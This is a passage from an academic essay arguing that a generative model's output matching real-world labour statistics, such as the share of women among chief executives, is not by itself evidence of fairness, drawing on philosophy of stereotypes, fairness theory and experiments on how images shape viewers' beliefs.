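The right figure also depends on the country. Respondents in Kazemi and colleagues' survey strongly associated secretaries with women in the United States but with men in India, so a model that gave the American proportion everywhere would look accurate in the United States and wrong in India. Many audits use American data partly because they are available. Kirk and colleagues chose them because much of GPT-2's training text was American and because no other major country published figures by gender, ethnicity and detailed occupation. The year can also matter when the tolerance is narrow. Gupta and Brown use a 2023 average of 31% for the share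 of chief executives who are women, while Zheng and colleagues use a more recent figure that is two points higher. Better data cannot settle which population a model ought to represent.

### Appearance and reported identity

Censuses and labour surveys generally record what people report about themselves or members of their household. An invented person has no identity to report, so an image classifier assigns categories based on appearance. The two sources therefore measure different things, even if the classifier's labels always match those of human viewers. For example, some people who report being Hispanic look white to strangers, so a classifier could count too few Hispanic people even if a model's images were perfectly representative of Americans. The comparison would be fairer if the reference figures came from running the same classifier on photographs of real workers.

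Text raises a similar difficulty. Zheng and colleagues compared the gender stated in each text with the sex recorded in population statistics, but warned that these are different constructs. Categories also limit what an evaluator can compare. Kirk and colleagues counted only women and men, so they could not detect whether GPT-2 left out non-binary people. Only five of the 12 places that Zheng and colleagues studied had usable data on race or ethnicity, and six had usable data on sexual orientation.

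When the images and the population statistics use different categories, the way an evaluator combines those categories can decide whether the two match. Gupta and Brown's classifier labelled 59.1% of their images as white and 8.9% as Middle Eastern. They did not compare these figures with the population, but the white share is within two points of the 57.8% of US residents who are non-Hispanic white. The US census has traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white, so a consistent comparison would add the two shares in the images. The total is 68.0%, about ten points above the population figure.

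### Arrests and drug use

Some official records measure what an institution does, although people read them as measures of public behaviour. Drug arrests, for instance, depend on where the police look and whom they stop as well as on who uses drugs. Puddifoot's *Stereotyping* reports that Black and white Americans use drugs at roughly the same rate, but that arrest rates don't reflect this. In one survey she cites, 95% of respondents asked to picture a drug user imagined a Black person.

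Suppose a group makes up 20% of a population and 20% of its drug users, but the police arrest drug users from this group at three times the rate of others. The group then accounts for 43% of arrests. If a model showed members of this group in 43% of its images of "a drug user", it would match the arrest record but more than double the group's true share of drug users. The arrest record is an inaccurate measure of who uses drugs, which is a different problem from a record that accurately describes an unjust situation.

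Philosophers disagree about what the example proves. In her book *How Stereotypes Deceive Us* (2021), Puddifoot uses it against the view that a stereotype makes judgements more accurate whenever it reflects some aspect of social reality. She argues that the stereotype linking Black people with drug use reflects a real difference in arrests but leads to false judgements about who uses drugs. Picinali (2025), in *Some Critical Thoughts on “How Stereotypes Deceive Us”*, objects that a belief about drug use reflects arrest rates only if arrests track drug use. If racist policing causes the difference in arrests, then arrests don't track drug use, and a defender of the view would not have to endorse the stereotype. Puddifoot (2025), in *Replies to Contributors*, agrees that the view is weak but suspects that many people implicitly rely on it when they defend stereotypes, which makes it worth refuting.

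Neither philosopher thinks that arrest rates show who uses drugs. Picinali's condition also applies to generative models, whose agreement with a record supports a claim of accuracy only if the record tracks what the prompt describes. Labour statistics come close for "a chief executive", because they count people who hold that job, but arrest statistics may not track who is "a drug user" or "a criminal".

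### What a report of a match must disclose

The statement "this model matches the labour statistics for chief executives" is too vague to interpret. On the output side, readers need:

- the version of the model, and whether the evaluator tested the bare model or a product with added instructions and filters
- the exact prompts, their language and the sampling settings
- the number of outputs for each prompt, with a confidence interval
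- the classifier's accuracy for each group, and whether the evaluator corrected for its errors
- the number of refusals and unstated cases, and how the evaluator treated them

Most of these items appear in the "Fairness Card", a standard form that Vladimirova and colleagues propose for anyone who claims that a generative model is fairer than before. Its mandatory fields don't specifically ask about a reference distribution, so a report of a match also has to state:

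- the source, country and year of the statistics
- whom they count and whom they are known to miss
- how the evaluator matched the words in the prompt to an official category
- whether the group labels come from self-reports, appearance or the text

The evaluator should also state the tolerance and set it before seeing the results. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that developers could still choose prompts that make their model look good. But if the developers publish the prompts, others can try different ones.

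## Accurate statistics of an unequal world

A model's outputs can match correct statistics without being fair. Take the best case for the match: over a very large number of outputs, a model makes 33.0% of its American chief executives women, and women really do hold 33.0% of those jobs. This still leaves a gap in the reasoning, which is easiest to find when the steps stand separately:

1. A match shows that the output distribution is close to the reference distribution.
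2. To conclude that the outputs have fair shares, an evaluator needs the reference to be a justified standard for the use in question, or in other words a target distribution.
3. The accuracy of a reference distribution does not make it a justified standard.
4. So a match with an accurate reference is not enough to support the conclusion that the outputs have fair shares.

The first premise follows from the definition of a match if we set aside measurement errors. The second and third are open to challenge.

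Someone could reject the second premise by saying that fairness depends on how developers build a model, regardless of the shares of each group in its outputs. On this view, a developer who trains on a broad sample of text and then leaves the model alone has treated everyone alike. But that model could differ widely from the labour statistics, while a developer who adjusted the outputs by hand could match them exactly, so a match would not be evidence of fairness in this sense. Someone could also say that no distribution is right for invented people, but then there is no standard for a match to meet. Both replies reject the premise, but they also undermine the inference from matching to fairness that the premise was blocking. Zheng and colleagues think that even a justified target isn't quite enough, because an evaluator also has to assume that outputs closer to the target are fairer. A rule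 that only required every group to appear sometimes would rank the same models differently.

The third premise matters most. If accuracy alone justified using a distribution as a standard, every accurate distribution would be justified, but accurate distributions conflict. Women are 33.0% of chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and no set of outputs can match both figures. The conflict can arise even within a single population. Zheng and colleagues point out that one could compare outputs with a country's residents or with existing media portrayals of those residents. The data for both comparisons could be accurate, but an evaluator who used the media portrayals as a target would be requiring models to repeat the media's past choices.

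Suppose a country's law bars women from becoming judges. Its official share of female judges is zero, and a model that never produces a woman when a user asks for "a judge" there matches that figure perfectly. Few people would take this as evidence that the model is fair to women, even though the figure is correct and describes the exact role in the prompt. The example therefore counts against the defense that only the distribution for that role matters. A user who wants to show what that country's courts look like does have a good reason to want only men, but this reason comes from the purpose of the picture, since the figure is accurate whether or not anyone has that purpose.

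The gap isn't limited to labour statistics. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) surveyed the fairness standards that researchers use for image generators and found three main families: equal shares for every group, shares that match real-world statistics, and equal image quality for every group. They object that some audits adopt equal shares without a good justification. An output share of 50% therefore needs justifying as much as one of 33% does.

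The conclusion is only that anyone who calls the shares fair needs a reason beyond their match with labour statistics. A model with 33% female executives may still be fair, and labour statistics may sometimes be the right target.

### Historical bias

Accurate data can still lead a model to produce outcomes that people have good reason not to want, a problem researchers call historical bias. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe it as a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model should carry forward, and stress that it can arise even with perfect measurement and sampling. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. They don't specify what share of the results should have shown women, but they say that a variety of people, including those affected,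 should weigh the possible harms, and that the decision about what to show may go against data that reflect the world perfectly.

Because the definition refers to unwanted outcomes, nobody can find historical bias by inspecting the data alone. They also have to say which outcomes are unwanted and why. Calling a share in a labour statistic historically biased is a judgement about what the share should have been, or at least about what a model should do with it. Critics of the statistic therefore have to justify their judgement, just as its defenders do.

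Better data can correct some biases, but not those that come from accurate records of an unequal world. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares two well-known cases. Commercial face classifiers misjudged up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, because their developers had built the training sets from the faces that were easiest to find. Collecting more varied faces is an obvious remedy. Amazon's hiring tool learned that the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", predicted rejection, because the historical records mostly showed men being hired. A larger sample of the same history would have taught it the same thing. Developers could instead reweight the records to imitate a different history, but they would then have to decide what that history should have been.

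Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, put the problem as a distinction between "the world as it is" and "the world as it should be". They argue that most statistical tests for bias compare a model only with the first. One common test requires the model to make mistakes equally often for two groups:

P(*Ŷ* ≠ *y* | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* ≠ *y* | *A* = 1)

Here *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *y* is the recorded answer and *A* is the person's group. Suppose a bank approved loans for 60% of men and 40% of women with the same finances. A model that reproduced all these decisions would make no mistakes for either group, so it would pass. Hellström and colleagues say such a result should be taken to mean that the model is "no more, or less, biased than the real world". An audit of an open prompt uses labour statistics in the same way as this example uses the bank's old decisions,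 except that the audit compares only totals, not individual cases.

Reproducing the bank's decisions is sometimes right. An applicant who wants to know whether the bank will approve a loan needs a prediction that accounts for the bank's prejudices, but advice to the bank on whom to approve should leave those prejudices out. The model, the data and the accuracy are the same in both cases, so accuracy can't explain why the first use is acceptable and the second is objectionable.

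Figures need not be equal for every group in the world as it should be, either. Hellström and colleagues mention arrests for violent crime, where men greatly outnumber women and few people would want a model to even out the rates. It seems natural to judge whether a gap is objectionable by asking how it came about.

### How an occupational share comes about

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, trace a hiring decision back through four stages. People are born with some potential, such as a disposition that would suit them to sales. They develop it to different degrees into actual abilities. Employers can't see these abilities directly, so they rely on measurements such as CVs, test scores and interviews, and then decide. A difference between groups can enter at each of the three steps:

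- **Development, from potential to ability.** If one group has less money, more of its members may have to take odd jobs instead of unpaid internships, and so learn less. Hertweck and colleagues call any such influence "life's bias", and leave open whether it is unjust.
- **Measurement, from ability to record.** A test may understate what one group can do.
- **Decision, from record to outcome.** An employer may treat equally good CVs differently.

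The same record can have causes at different steps. In an example that Hertweck and colleagues take from Reuben Binns, women have worse loan repayment records than men. Lenders may have let men pay late without marking it against them, which would be a fault in the measurement. Or more women may be single parents who actually find repayment harder, which would be life's bias.

Zheng and colleagues apply this sequence to occupations, where the share of women in a job is what remains after all the steps. For a chief executive there are many of them, since the person has usually gone through school, a first job and several promotions. A simplified version with three steps shows how much information the final share loses. Let equal numbers of women and men start out, and for each step divide the women's rate of getting through by the men's. The final ratio of women to men is then the product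 of the three:

*r* = *r*(qualify) × *r*(apply) × *r*(selected)

The share of women in the job is *r* / (1 + *r*). Five imaginary countries could have these figures:

| Source of the difference | Qualify | Apply | Selected | Women in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Applications | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Selection | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Selection, partly offset by education | 1.25 | 1 | 0.4 | 33% |
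| Selection, fully offset by education | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

A model that makes a third of its characters women would match the first four countries equally well, although women there face different obstacles, or possibly none in the second. In the fourth country, women are better qualified than men, but employers choose them at less than half the rate they choose men. In the fifth, the final share is even, but the selection is as lopsided as in the third. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how biases can cancel out in the same way inside an algorithm, which can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another so that the outcomes look fair overall.

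Knowing all three ratios would not be enough to identify the injustice. A low application ratio may mean that women prefer other work, or that they expect employers to turn them down. A low selection ratio may come from open prejudice, a relevant difference in experience, or a rule that looks neutral. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a rule: a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, which excludes applicants of other nationalities however fluent they are.

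Moral theories also differ on which causes of inequality are unjust. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when people are not responsible for them, including those due to inborn talent. John Rawls's theory allows inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth doesn't influence them and that the institutions producing them do as much as possible for the worst off. Hertweck and colleagues discuss another view, which luck egalitarians would reject, that parents who read bedtime stories to their children never create an unjust advantage, even if the custom is more common in some cultures than others. The theories still give the same answer in many real cases. Hertweck and colleagues think the present-day United States is very unjust according to both luck egalitarianism and Rawls.

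It is difficult to find out whether a share has unjust causes, and knowing the answer may not settle what to do about it. One simple rule would be to even out the groups if the causes are unjust and leave them alone if they aren't. Hertweck and colleagues argue against a version of this rule for decisions about real people, with a counterexample in each direction.

In the first case, everyone starts with the same risk of a severe congenital disorder, but pollution raises it in poor neighbourhoods, where discrimination has forced one group to live. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with a migraine about once a month. If doctors have a perfect test, they will treat this group more often. The difference in treatment rates has an unjust cause, but nobody has a complaint against the unequal rates, because equalizing them would mean withholding treatment from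 a child who needs it or giving migraines to one who doesn't.

In the second example, rescuers send drones to a flooded city and its suburbs. Each flight saves more people in the dense city, so a system that maximises lives saved leaves most of the suburbs until later. One group lives mainly in the suburbs, but not because of any injustice. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness still requires a more equal chance of rescue, even if it has to be balanced against the total number saved. They concede that this example is less robust than the first, and a reader who prioritises the number of lives saved can reject it.

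The medical case alone shows that an unjust cause doesn't always create a duty to equalise, because the treatment doctors distribute helps some people and harms others. Repeated answers to an open prompt instead distribute appearances in pictures and stories. Proof that a group's share of a workforce has unjust causes would therefore be a reason to look harder at how the pictures affect people. But neither that nor proof of just causes would by itself determine what share the group should have in the pictures. Zheng and colleagues extend this reasoning from decisions to invented characters, and they present the extension as an analogy, not as something Hertweck and colleagues established.

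### The distance from the target

If the reference and the target differ, a match with the reference puts a minimum on how far the outputs are from the target. Let *T* be the target distribution, *R* the reference and *Q* the outputs. The triangle inequality gives

*d*(*T*, *Q*) ≥ *d*(*T*, *R*) − *d*(*R*, *Q*)

If the reference is 33.0% women and the target is 49.8%, *d*(*T*, *R*) is 16.8 percentage points. Outputs within 2 points of the reference are then at least 14.8 points from the target. The same inequality also gives a maximum distance of *d*(*T*, *R*) + *d*(*R*, *Q*), which is 18.8 points here. Outputs that match the reference are therefore about as far from the target as the reference is.

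If the reference is the right target, *d*(*T*, *R*) is zero and a closer match is better. If the right target is 49.8%, a closer match raises the outputs' minimum distance from the target, from 14.8 points to 16.8 when they match the reference exactly. The same finding can therefore be evidence for or against fair shares, depending on which target is right, which the finding doesn't establish.

There is an exception when the target distribution *T* is close to the reference distribution *R*. With a target of 36% and a reference of 33%, outputs within 2 points of the reference would be 1 to 5 points from the target, which many evaluators would accept. A match within *ε* of the reference rules out being within *δ* of the target only if *d*(*T*, *R*) is greater than *ε* + *δ*. The choice between matching the workforce and matching the resident population may hardly matter for an occupation whose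 make-up is close to that of the population.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the current workforce is the right target for chief executives and a 70% chance that the resident population is. If she learns that a model's outputs match the workforce almost exactly, the probability that they have the right shares is 30%, because they have them only if the workforce is the right target. More outputs or a closer match cannot raise this probability. The number of women in the outputs is no evidence about which target is justified, so she needs a better argument about the target to become more confident.

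These calculations require a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. The difference in shares satisfies it, as does the total variation distance for more than two groups. Zheng and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure from information theory, for their main results, and it does not satisfy the inequality. On its scale from 0 to 1, all-female and all-male outputs are 1 apart, although each is only about 0.31 from an even split. Under the triangle inequality, they could be at most 0.62 apart. When Zheng and colleagues need such a bound, they take the square root of the divergence, because the square root satisfies the inequality.

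A match with real-world statistics rules out amplification beyond the tolerance, whatever the evaluator's target is. This has some value even for an evaluator whose target is the resident population. If 33% of the executives a model generates are women, its outputs are 16.8 points from her target. A model that amplified the male majority until only 5% were women would be 44.8 points away. She can reasonably prefer the first model without thinking its shares are fair.

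### Is a mirror to blame for what it shows?

A defender of matching can object that this asks too much of a model, because a model that reproduces the workforce's imbalance without adding to it isn't to blame for what company boards have done.

The model's developers didn't appoint the chief executives, but being blameless for the imbalance doesn't make their model's outputs fair. The argument above is about whether a match is good evidence of fairness, not about who is to blame for the state of the workforce. Saying that the model adds nothing to the skew only means that it doesn't amplify it, which was already assumed in the previous calculation.

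The comparison with a mirror also fails because a mirror shows whatever stands in front of it, while an invented CEO has no original, so someone has to choose a population for the model to reflect. That choice remains even among actual chief executives. Women were 27% of American chief executives in the figures that the University of Washington reported in 2015, while Suresh and Guttag's figure for the Fortune 500 three years later was 5%. Most of the gap exists because the first figure includes the heads of much smaller organisations. Two models could therefore both reflect American chief executives accurately while one showed more than five times as many women as the other.

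People act on the pictures a model shows them, and accurate pictures can still cause harm. Suresh and Guttag separate allocative harm, in which a group loses opportunities or resources, from representational harm, in which a system diminishes a group's identity. They mention a search engine that disproportionately showed advertisements about criminal records to people who searched for African American names. If lenders turned down applicants because of these advertisements, the harm would be allocative. Even if no lender did, the advertisements would still have spread a stereotype, which is a representational harm. The reply that boards are to blame works only if the pictures don't affect viewers, and matching real-world statistics can't establish that.

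A widely used model may also change the world it depicts. Suresh and Guttag describe machine learning as a cycle in which decisions influenced by models shape the world from which developers next collect data. Hellström and colleagues give the example of software that sends more police to areas with many recorded arrests, where the police then make more arrests. It is much less clear whether pictures of chief executives have any comparable effect on who becomes one. The possibility is only a reason to investigate, for each use, the claim that a model "just shows what is there". For a picture that only the user will see, the claim may well be close enough to the truth.

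### Free choice and the two worldviews

Another objection accepts that an unjust share would be a doubtful standard, but denies that this share is unjust. Women and men may want different things from work, and if fewer women than men want to run companies, then the 33% share reflects their choices and matching it respects those choices.

This could be true of some occupations, and the four-step argument doesn't rule it out, because none of its premises is that the labour market is unjust. But the objection adds a premise about why the share is 33%, and the accuracy of the figure doesn't support that premise. In the table of imaginary countries, only the second fits the objection, though three others have the same share.

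Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why people can look at the same data and draw opposite conclusions. They distinguish the qualities on which someone would ideally base a decision, which they call the construct space, from the features that are available, the observed space. A university may want to admit students with perseverance, for example, but have only their answers to a questionnaire about it. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so people have to make assumptions about it:

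- On the worldview **"what you see is what you get"**, the observed features represent the underlying qualities well. If groups differ in the data, they differ in reality.
- On the **structural bias** worldview, the process of observation distorts some groups more than others. People who hold it usually add the axiom "we're all equal", which states that the groups are essentially alike in the qualities that matter.

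These assumptions lead to incompatible policies. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under the first worldview, a procedure can be fair by treating people with similar observed features similarly, and that forcing equal results across groups would be unfair. Under the second, treating people according to their observed features passes on the distortion, and avoiding discrimination requires equal results across groups if the groups really are alike.

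Someone who explains the share of female executives by free choice takes the first view of the labour market, that the people in the job are those who wanted it and could do it. But a test may measure ability perfectly and still record the effects of a bad school. Hertweck and colleagues would call this life's bias without measurement bias. The free-choice explanation requires life's bias to be absent or harmless too, which this worldview does not guarantee. Friedler and colleagues allow for such cases with a second reading of "we're all equal", on which groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control that a decision should ignore. Hertweck and colleagues think it clearer to keep the two claims apart, since groups can have equal potential at birth without having equal abilities at thirty.

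Some evidence could help to decide between the worldviews, at least for the steps of measurement and selection:

| What to examine | Result that favours "what you see is what you get" | Result that favours structural bias |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores and later performance | The same score predicts the same performance in both groups | One group performs better than its scores predict |
| Identical applications under a woman's and a man's name | Employers respond equally often | Employers respond less often to one of them |
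| Selection with the candidates' identities hidden | The shares stay about the same | The gap narrows |

Friedler and colleagues cite research that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, function differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. This is evidence of structural bias in one test for one group, so a similar claim about chief executives would need separate evidence.

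*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) sets out more formally what is needed to recover the decisions people deserved from those they received. Researchers can't observe the deserved decisions, so they need an assumption about what makes such decisions fair, another about how unfairness distorts them, and an additional variable that carries information about what people deserved without affecting the distortion. For promotions, this variable might be the score on a work sample that outside assessors mark anonymously and managers never see. The share of women among those promoted doesn't provide the assumptions or the variable.

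Choice is harder to test than selection. If many more women apply for executive jobs after companies offer childcare or shorter hours, the old gap in applications was partly due to circumstances. If nothing changes, preference becomes a better explanation, though women may also doubt that the companies mean it. Experiments also can't settle whether a gap that results from free choices is just. Hertweck and colleagues observe that two people with the same potential can choose differently, but when two large groups with the same potential make systematically different choices, something must have caused the pattern, and the individuals are hardly responsible for that cause. A luck egalitarian may conclude that the resulting gap is unjust even though each person chose freely. Someone who sees nothing wrong with the influence of families and cultures, through bedtime stories for example, can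 accept the same facts and call the gap just. Following the economist John Roemer, Friedler and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to when in a person's life society should equalize opportunities and from what point people should answer for their own choices.

If the evidence and the moral argument both supported free choice, the labour statistics would no longer reflect an injustice, and there would be one less reason not to use them as a target. A defender of matching would still have to explain why fictional executives should follow the career choices of real ones. For instance, the target that Zheng and colleagues construct from the resident population depends on the claim that a character in a story set in the United States could be any of its residents, and that each of them should count equally. Someone could accept that claim without thinking that women's share of executive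 jobs is unjust.

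## True generalisations, stereotypes and what viewers learn from images

Pictures that show the real shares of women and men in a job can still mislead viewers about what women and men are good at, what could change and whom to hire. This weakens the argument that matching does viewers no harm because it teaches them the truth about the workforce. How often accurate pictures mislead people is less clear, because most experiments have shown exaggerated shares, or shares chosen without regard to the real ones.

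### Accuracy and projectability

Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning the range of circumstances to which people can legitimately extend it. Anyone who believes a statistic also has some implicit idea of that range, and if that idea is wrong, they will make mistakes in reasoning even when the statistic is accurate.

*Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, the write-up of an interview with her on the podcast Hear This Idea, gives a hypothetical example in which almost all Dalmatians in Britain are infertile and a friend asks whether to have hers spayed. It would be a mistake to tell her not to bother, since the other dogs are infertile only because their owners had them spayed. The statistic is correct, but it doesn't extend to a dog whose owner is still deciding.

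Even a survey of every chief executive in the United States, which would have no sampling error, wouldn't show how many would be women if companies promoted people differently.

Consider a viewer who sees hundreds of American chief executives from a model that matches the workforce, so about two-thirds are men. If she concludes that about two-thirds of current chief executives are men, she is right. If she concludes that this will never change, or that men are better at the job, she is extending the figure to circumstances it doesn't describe. The imaginary countries in the previous section show how wrong she could be. Suppose employers in each country begin to select women and men at the same rate, and nothing else changes:

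| Source of the difference | Women in the job now | Women after equal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 33% | 33% |
| Applications | 33% | 33% |
| Selection | 33% | 50% |
| Selection, partly offset by education | 33% | 56% |
| Selection, fully offset by education | 50% | 67% |

Accurate pictures would look the same in the first four countries, although the share of women would stay at 33% in two of them and rise to half or more in the other two. In the fourth, more women than men qualify for the job, so a viewer who inferred that men were more capable would have it backwards. Equal shares can also mislead. A viewer in the fifth country might conclude that its employers treat women and men alike, when they select women at half the rate they select men.

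People can also go wrong by refusing to generalise from a statistic. Hear This Idea mentions that women are about 20% of American students majoring in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and that men score about half a standard deviation higher on spatial tasks. It would be a guess to assume that upbringing explains either all or none of such differences. Old people might sprint a little faster if nobody expected them to be slow, but they would still be slower than the young.

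One could reply that these mistakes are the viewer's, since a table of labour statistics invites the same ones and nobody calls the table unfair. This is a good reply to the claim that Munton's argument proves matched outputs are unfair, because the argument only identifies a risk. But a table usually comes with its date, source and coverage, while a picture of an executive has none of these. Users also rarely see the whole distribution. If a model draws women 33% of the time, a user who asks for four pictures will get four men about one time in five.

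In a later paper, *Lost in (Modal) Space*, Munton (2023) assumes that people learn what is possible from experience. She argues that fitting beliefs to the evidence can then help them know the actual world but make it harder to know how things could be. This is a weak objection to showing 33% female executives, because a third is enough to make clear that women can do the job. It is a stronger objection in the case of the country that bars women from becoming judges, where a model that matched the statistics perfectly would never show a female judge.

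### True beliefs that distort judgements of individuals

A true generalisation can also affect how people interpret evidence about one person. Madva (2022), in *From Falsehood to Truth, and From Truth to Error*, discusses an example from Puddifoot's book on stereotypes. Heart disease is more common in men, but a doctor who knows this may take a woman's symptoms less seriously and miss the disease. In the UK, women are 50% more likely than men to receive a wrong diagnosis after a heart attack. That figure alone doesn't establish that the generalisation is to blame, but it gives the worry some empirical support. A recruiter who knows that most executives are men might similarly read an ambiguous CV as less senior when it has a woman's name.

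Madva wonders whether some true generalisations about groups are accurate enough to count as reflecting reality. Suppose 10% of one group and 9% of another are open-minded. Someone who knows only that the second group is "significantly less open-minded" believes something true, but has a poor idea of the facts. If the problem is vagueness, more precise information should help, which favours matching real-world statistics. A viewer who learns that a third of executives are women is better informed than one who learns only that most are men. But to learn this from images, she has to remember them as a proportion, and psychologists disagree about how much people rely on proportions when they think about groups.

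### Generic and statistical beliefs

"A third of chief executives are women" is a statistical belief, because it concerns how many members of a category have some feature. "Chief executives are men" is a generic belief, because it concerns the category as a whole and doesn't specify a number. Bian and Cimpian, in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*, point out that generic beliefs can differ greatly from the statistics. People accept that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, but they don't accept that "books are paperbacks", although most books are.

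The two psychologists were responding to their colleague Lee Jussim, who argues that stereotypes are largely accurate. By "stereotype" he means any belief about the attributes of a group. Such beliefs can't all be false, because if it's wrong to believe that two groups differ, it's right to believe that they don't. Jussim's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* cites more than 50 studies that compared people's beliefs with a measure of the facts, such as census figures on graduation rates. When researchers average the estimates of many people, the correlation with the facts is nearly always above 0.50. About half of the correlations for single individuals are also that high, compared with fewer than 5% of all effects in social psychology. He adds that people rely on stereotypes mainly when they know little about the individual, and largely set them aside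 when they have clear, relevant information.

Kay and colleagues found something similar for jobs. Before participants saw any pictures, their estimates of the share of women in each occupation closely followed the official figures (*R*² = 0.72). If viewers' beliefs are already roughly accurate, pictures that match the real shares should change them little, while pictures that exaggerate the imbalance or show equal shares could make them less accurate.

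Bian and Cimpian present a dilemma. If stereotypes are statistical beliefs, they may well be accurate, but they may not have much influence on how people judge others. In an experiment by Khemlani and colleagues, people's generic beliefs predicted what they expected of an unfamiliar member of a category better than their estimates of percentages did. The effect was 53% larger, though the estimates still contributed. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, studies of percentages don't test them, and there are four reasons to doubt their accuracy:

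- People accept them on little evidence, as with the mosquitoes.
- Counterexamples don't dislodge them. Four-year-olds who heard that "pagons", an invented category, are friendly and then saw a counterexample still expected new pagons to be friendly as often as other children did.
- They suggest that a feature is nearly universal. Most adults who hear an unfamiliar generic statement assume that it holds for more than 90% of the category.
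- People take them to describe something inherent in the group, even when the cause lies elsewhere.

On this account, a viewer could see images in which a third of the executives are women, report that proportion correctly, and still conclude that executives are men and that this is in the nature of the job.

Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian have no data on how many stereotypes are generic, and that beliefs about mosquitoes are no evidence about beliefs about people. He accuses them of a "processistic fallacy", pointing to a mental process that could cause errors without measuring any errors. He also doubts that generic beliefs are as sweeping as critics assume. He agrees that "Alaska is cold", for example, but doesn't think it is cold everywhere in Alaska every day. Finally, he argues that people's estimates about groups are related to the facts, which they wouldn't be if people had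 little statistical understanding of groups.

His last argument doesn't answer Bian and Cimpian, because they allow that people may know the percentages and still judge individuals by a generic belief. He is right, though, that they haven't measured how often this happens with social groups. He also accepts that some stereotypes are inaccurate, such as those about national character when researchers compare them with personality tests, and that political stereotypes generally exaggerate real differences. Jussim et al. (2018) say in *Unasked Questions* that psychologists have yet to ask when and how relying on a stereotype makes judgements of individuals more accurate. This question matters more for hiring than whether people can estimate percentages.

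A high correlation also doesn't mean that the percentages match. If three jobs have 20%, 50% and 80% women and someone guesses 5%, 50% and 95%, the correlation is perfect, but two of the guesses are off by 15 points. Contreras found a correlation of 0.87 between the share of men in generated images and in US labour data, even though the images overstated the share of men in male-dominated jobs.

### Experiments with image search results

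Kay and colleagues tested whether image search results change people's estimates of the percentage of workers in a job who are women. They first asked Americans for estimates for various jobs, hiding the question among three others. Two weeks later, the same people saw a set of search results for each job and answered again. The researchers had manipulated the proportion of women in each set. Some sets matched the labour statistics as closely as eight pictures can, and some matched Google's own results. Others swapped the shares of men and women from one of those two sources, showed equal numbers of men and women, or showed only men or only women.

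Their analysis pooled all the sets, so it doesn't isolate the effect of accurate ones. With every share written as a number from 0 to 1, it produced this formula:

estimate after = 0.074 + 0.803 × estimate before + 0.070 × share of women in the results

For someone who first estimates that 33% of chief executives are women, the formula predicts a second estimate of 34% after all-male results, 36% after results with 33% women, 37% after equal shares and 41% after all-female results. The difference between matched and equal shares is only about one percentage point. These figures reflect the effect of a single small set of pictures immediately after people saw it. Kay and colleagues suggest that years of accurate results might improve people's estimates, and that years of exaggerated ones might make them worse, but they didn't test either.

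Pictures have a much larger effect when people know nothing about the job. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans pictures for four unfamiliar occupations, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). For each occupation, participants saw either 90% men or equal numbers of women and men. They then said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, and chose between a male and a female candidate for it. Participants answered "a woman" 58% of the time after seeing equal numbers, compared with 31% after seeing mostly men. The published test statistics imply that they chose the female candidate about 64% of the time after seeing equal numbers and 39% after seeing mostly men.

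Neither set was meant to match the real gender ratios in these occupations. Vlasceanu and Amodio took the proportions of men and women from image searches for the word "person" in different countries, which returned about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey and about 50% in Iceland and Finland. The participants had little idea how many perukers are women, so they couldn't have known whether the pictures overstated the share of men. If 90% of perukers really were men, the same pictures would have been accurate, and there is no reason to think the participants would have chosen differently.

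This is the best evidence that accurate shares can influence decisions in a harmful way. Someone who sees mostly male pictures of perukers can reasonably infer that the next one they meet will probably be a man, but not that a man should get the job. Kay and colleagues found that earlier beliefs dominate for familiar occupations, so the effect would probably be smaller for chief executives.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of image and text searches. In a sample of 423 Americans, some searched Google for images of 22 occupations each, some searched for news text about them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. All participants then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from zero than those of the other two groups. For "model",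 the average rating was −0.62 after image searches and −0.32 after text searches.

These participants drew on results that overstate the share of men. Across 685 occupations, Google's images averaged 0.15 on the same scale (equivalent to about 57% men), compared with 0.08 (about 54%) in official employment figures. One of the findings may still apply to accurate pictures. Among participants who had uploaded a gendered description, those who used images gave more strongly gendered ratings than those who used text, even after the researchers controlled for how gendered the material was overall. Text can also leave out a doctor's gender, which a picture of the doctor's face usually shows. An image model and a language model that depict men and women in the same proportions might therefore affect people differently.

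### Experiments with AI systems

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot tested whether generated images change viewers' judgements. On each trial, participants saw photographs of six people, a woman and a man from each of three racial groups, and picked the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They picked the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%.

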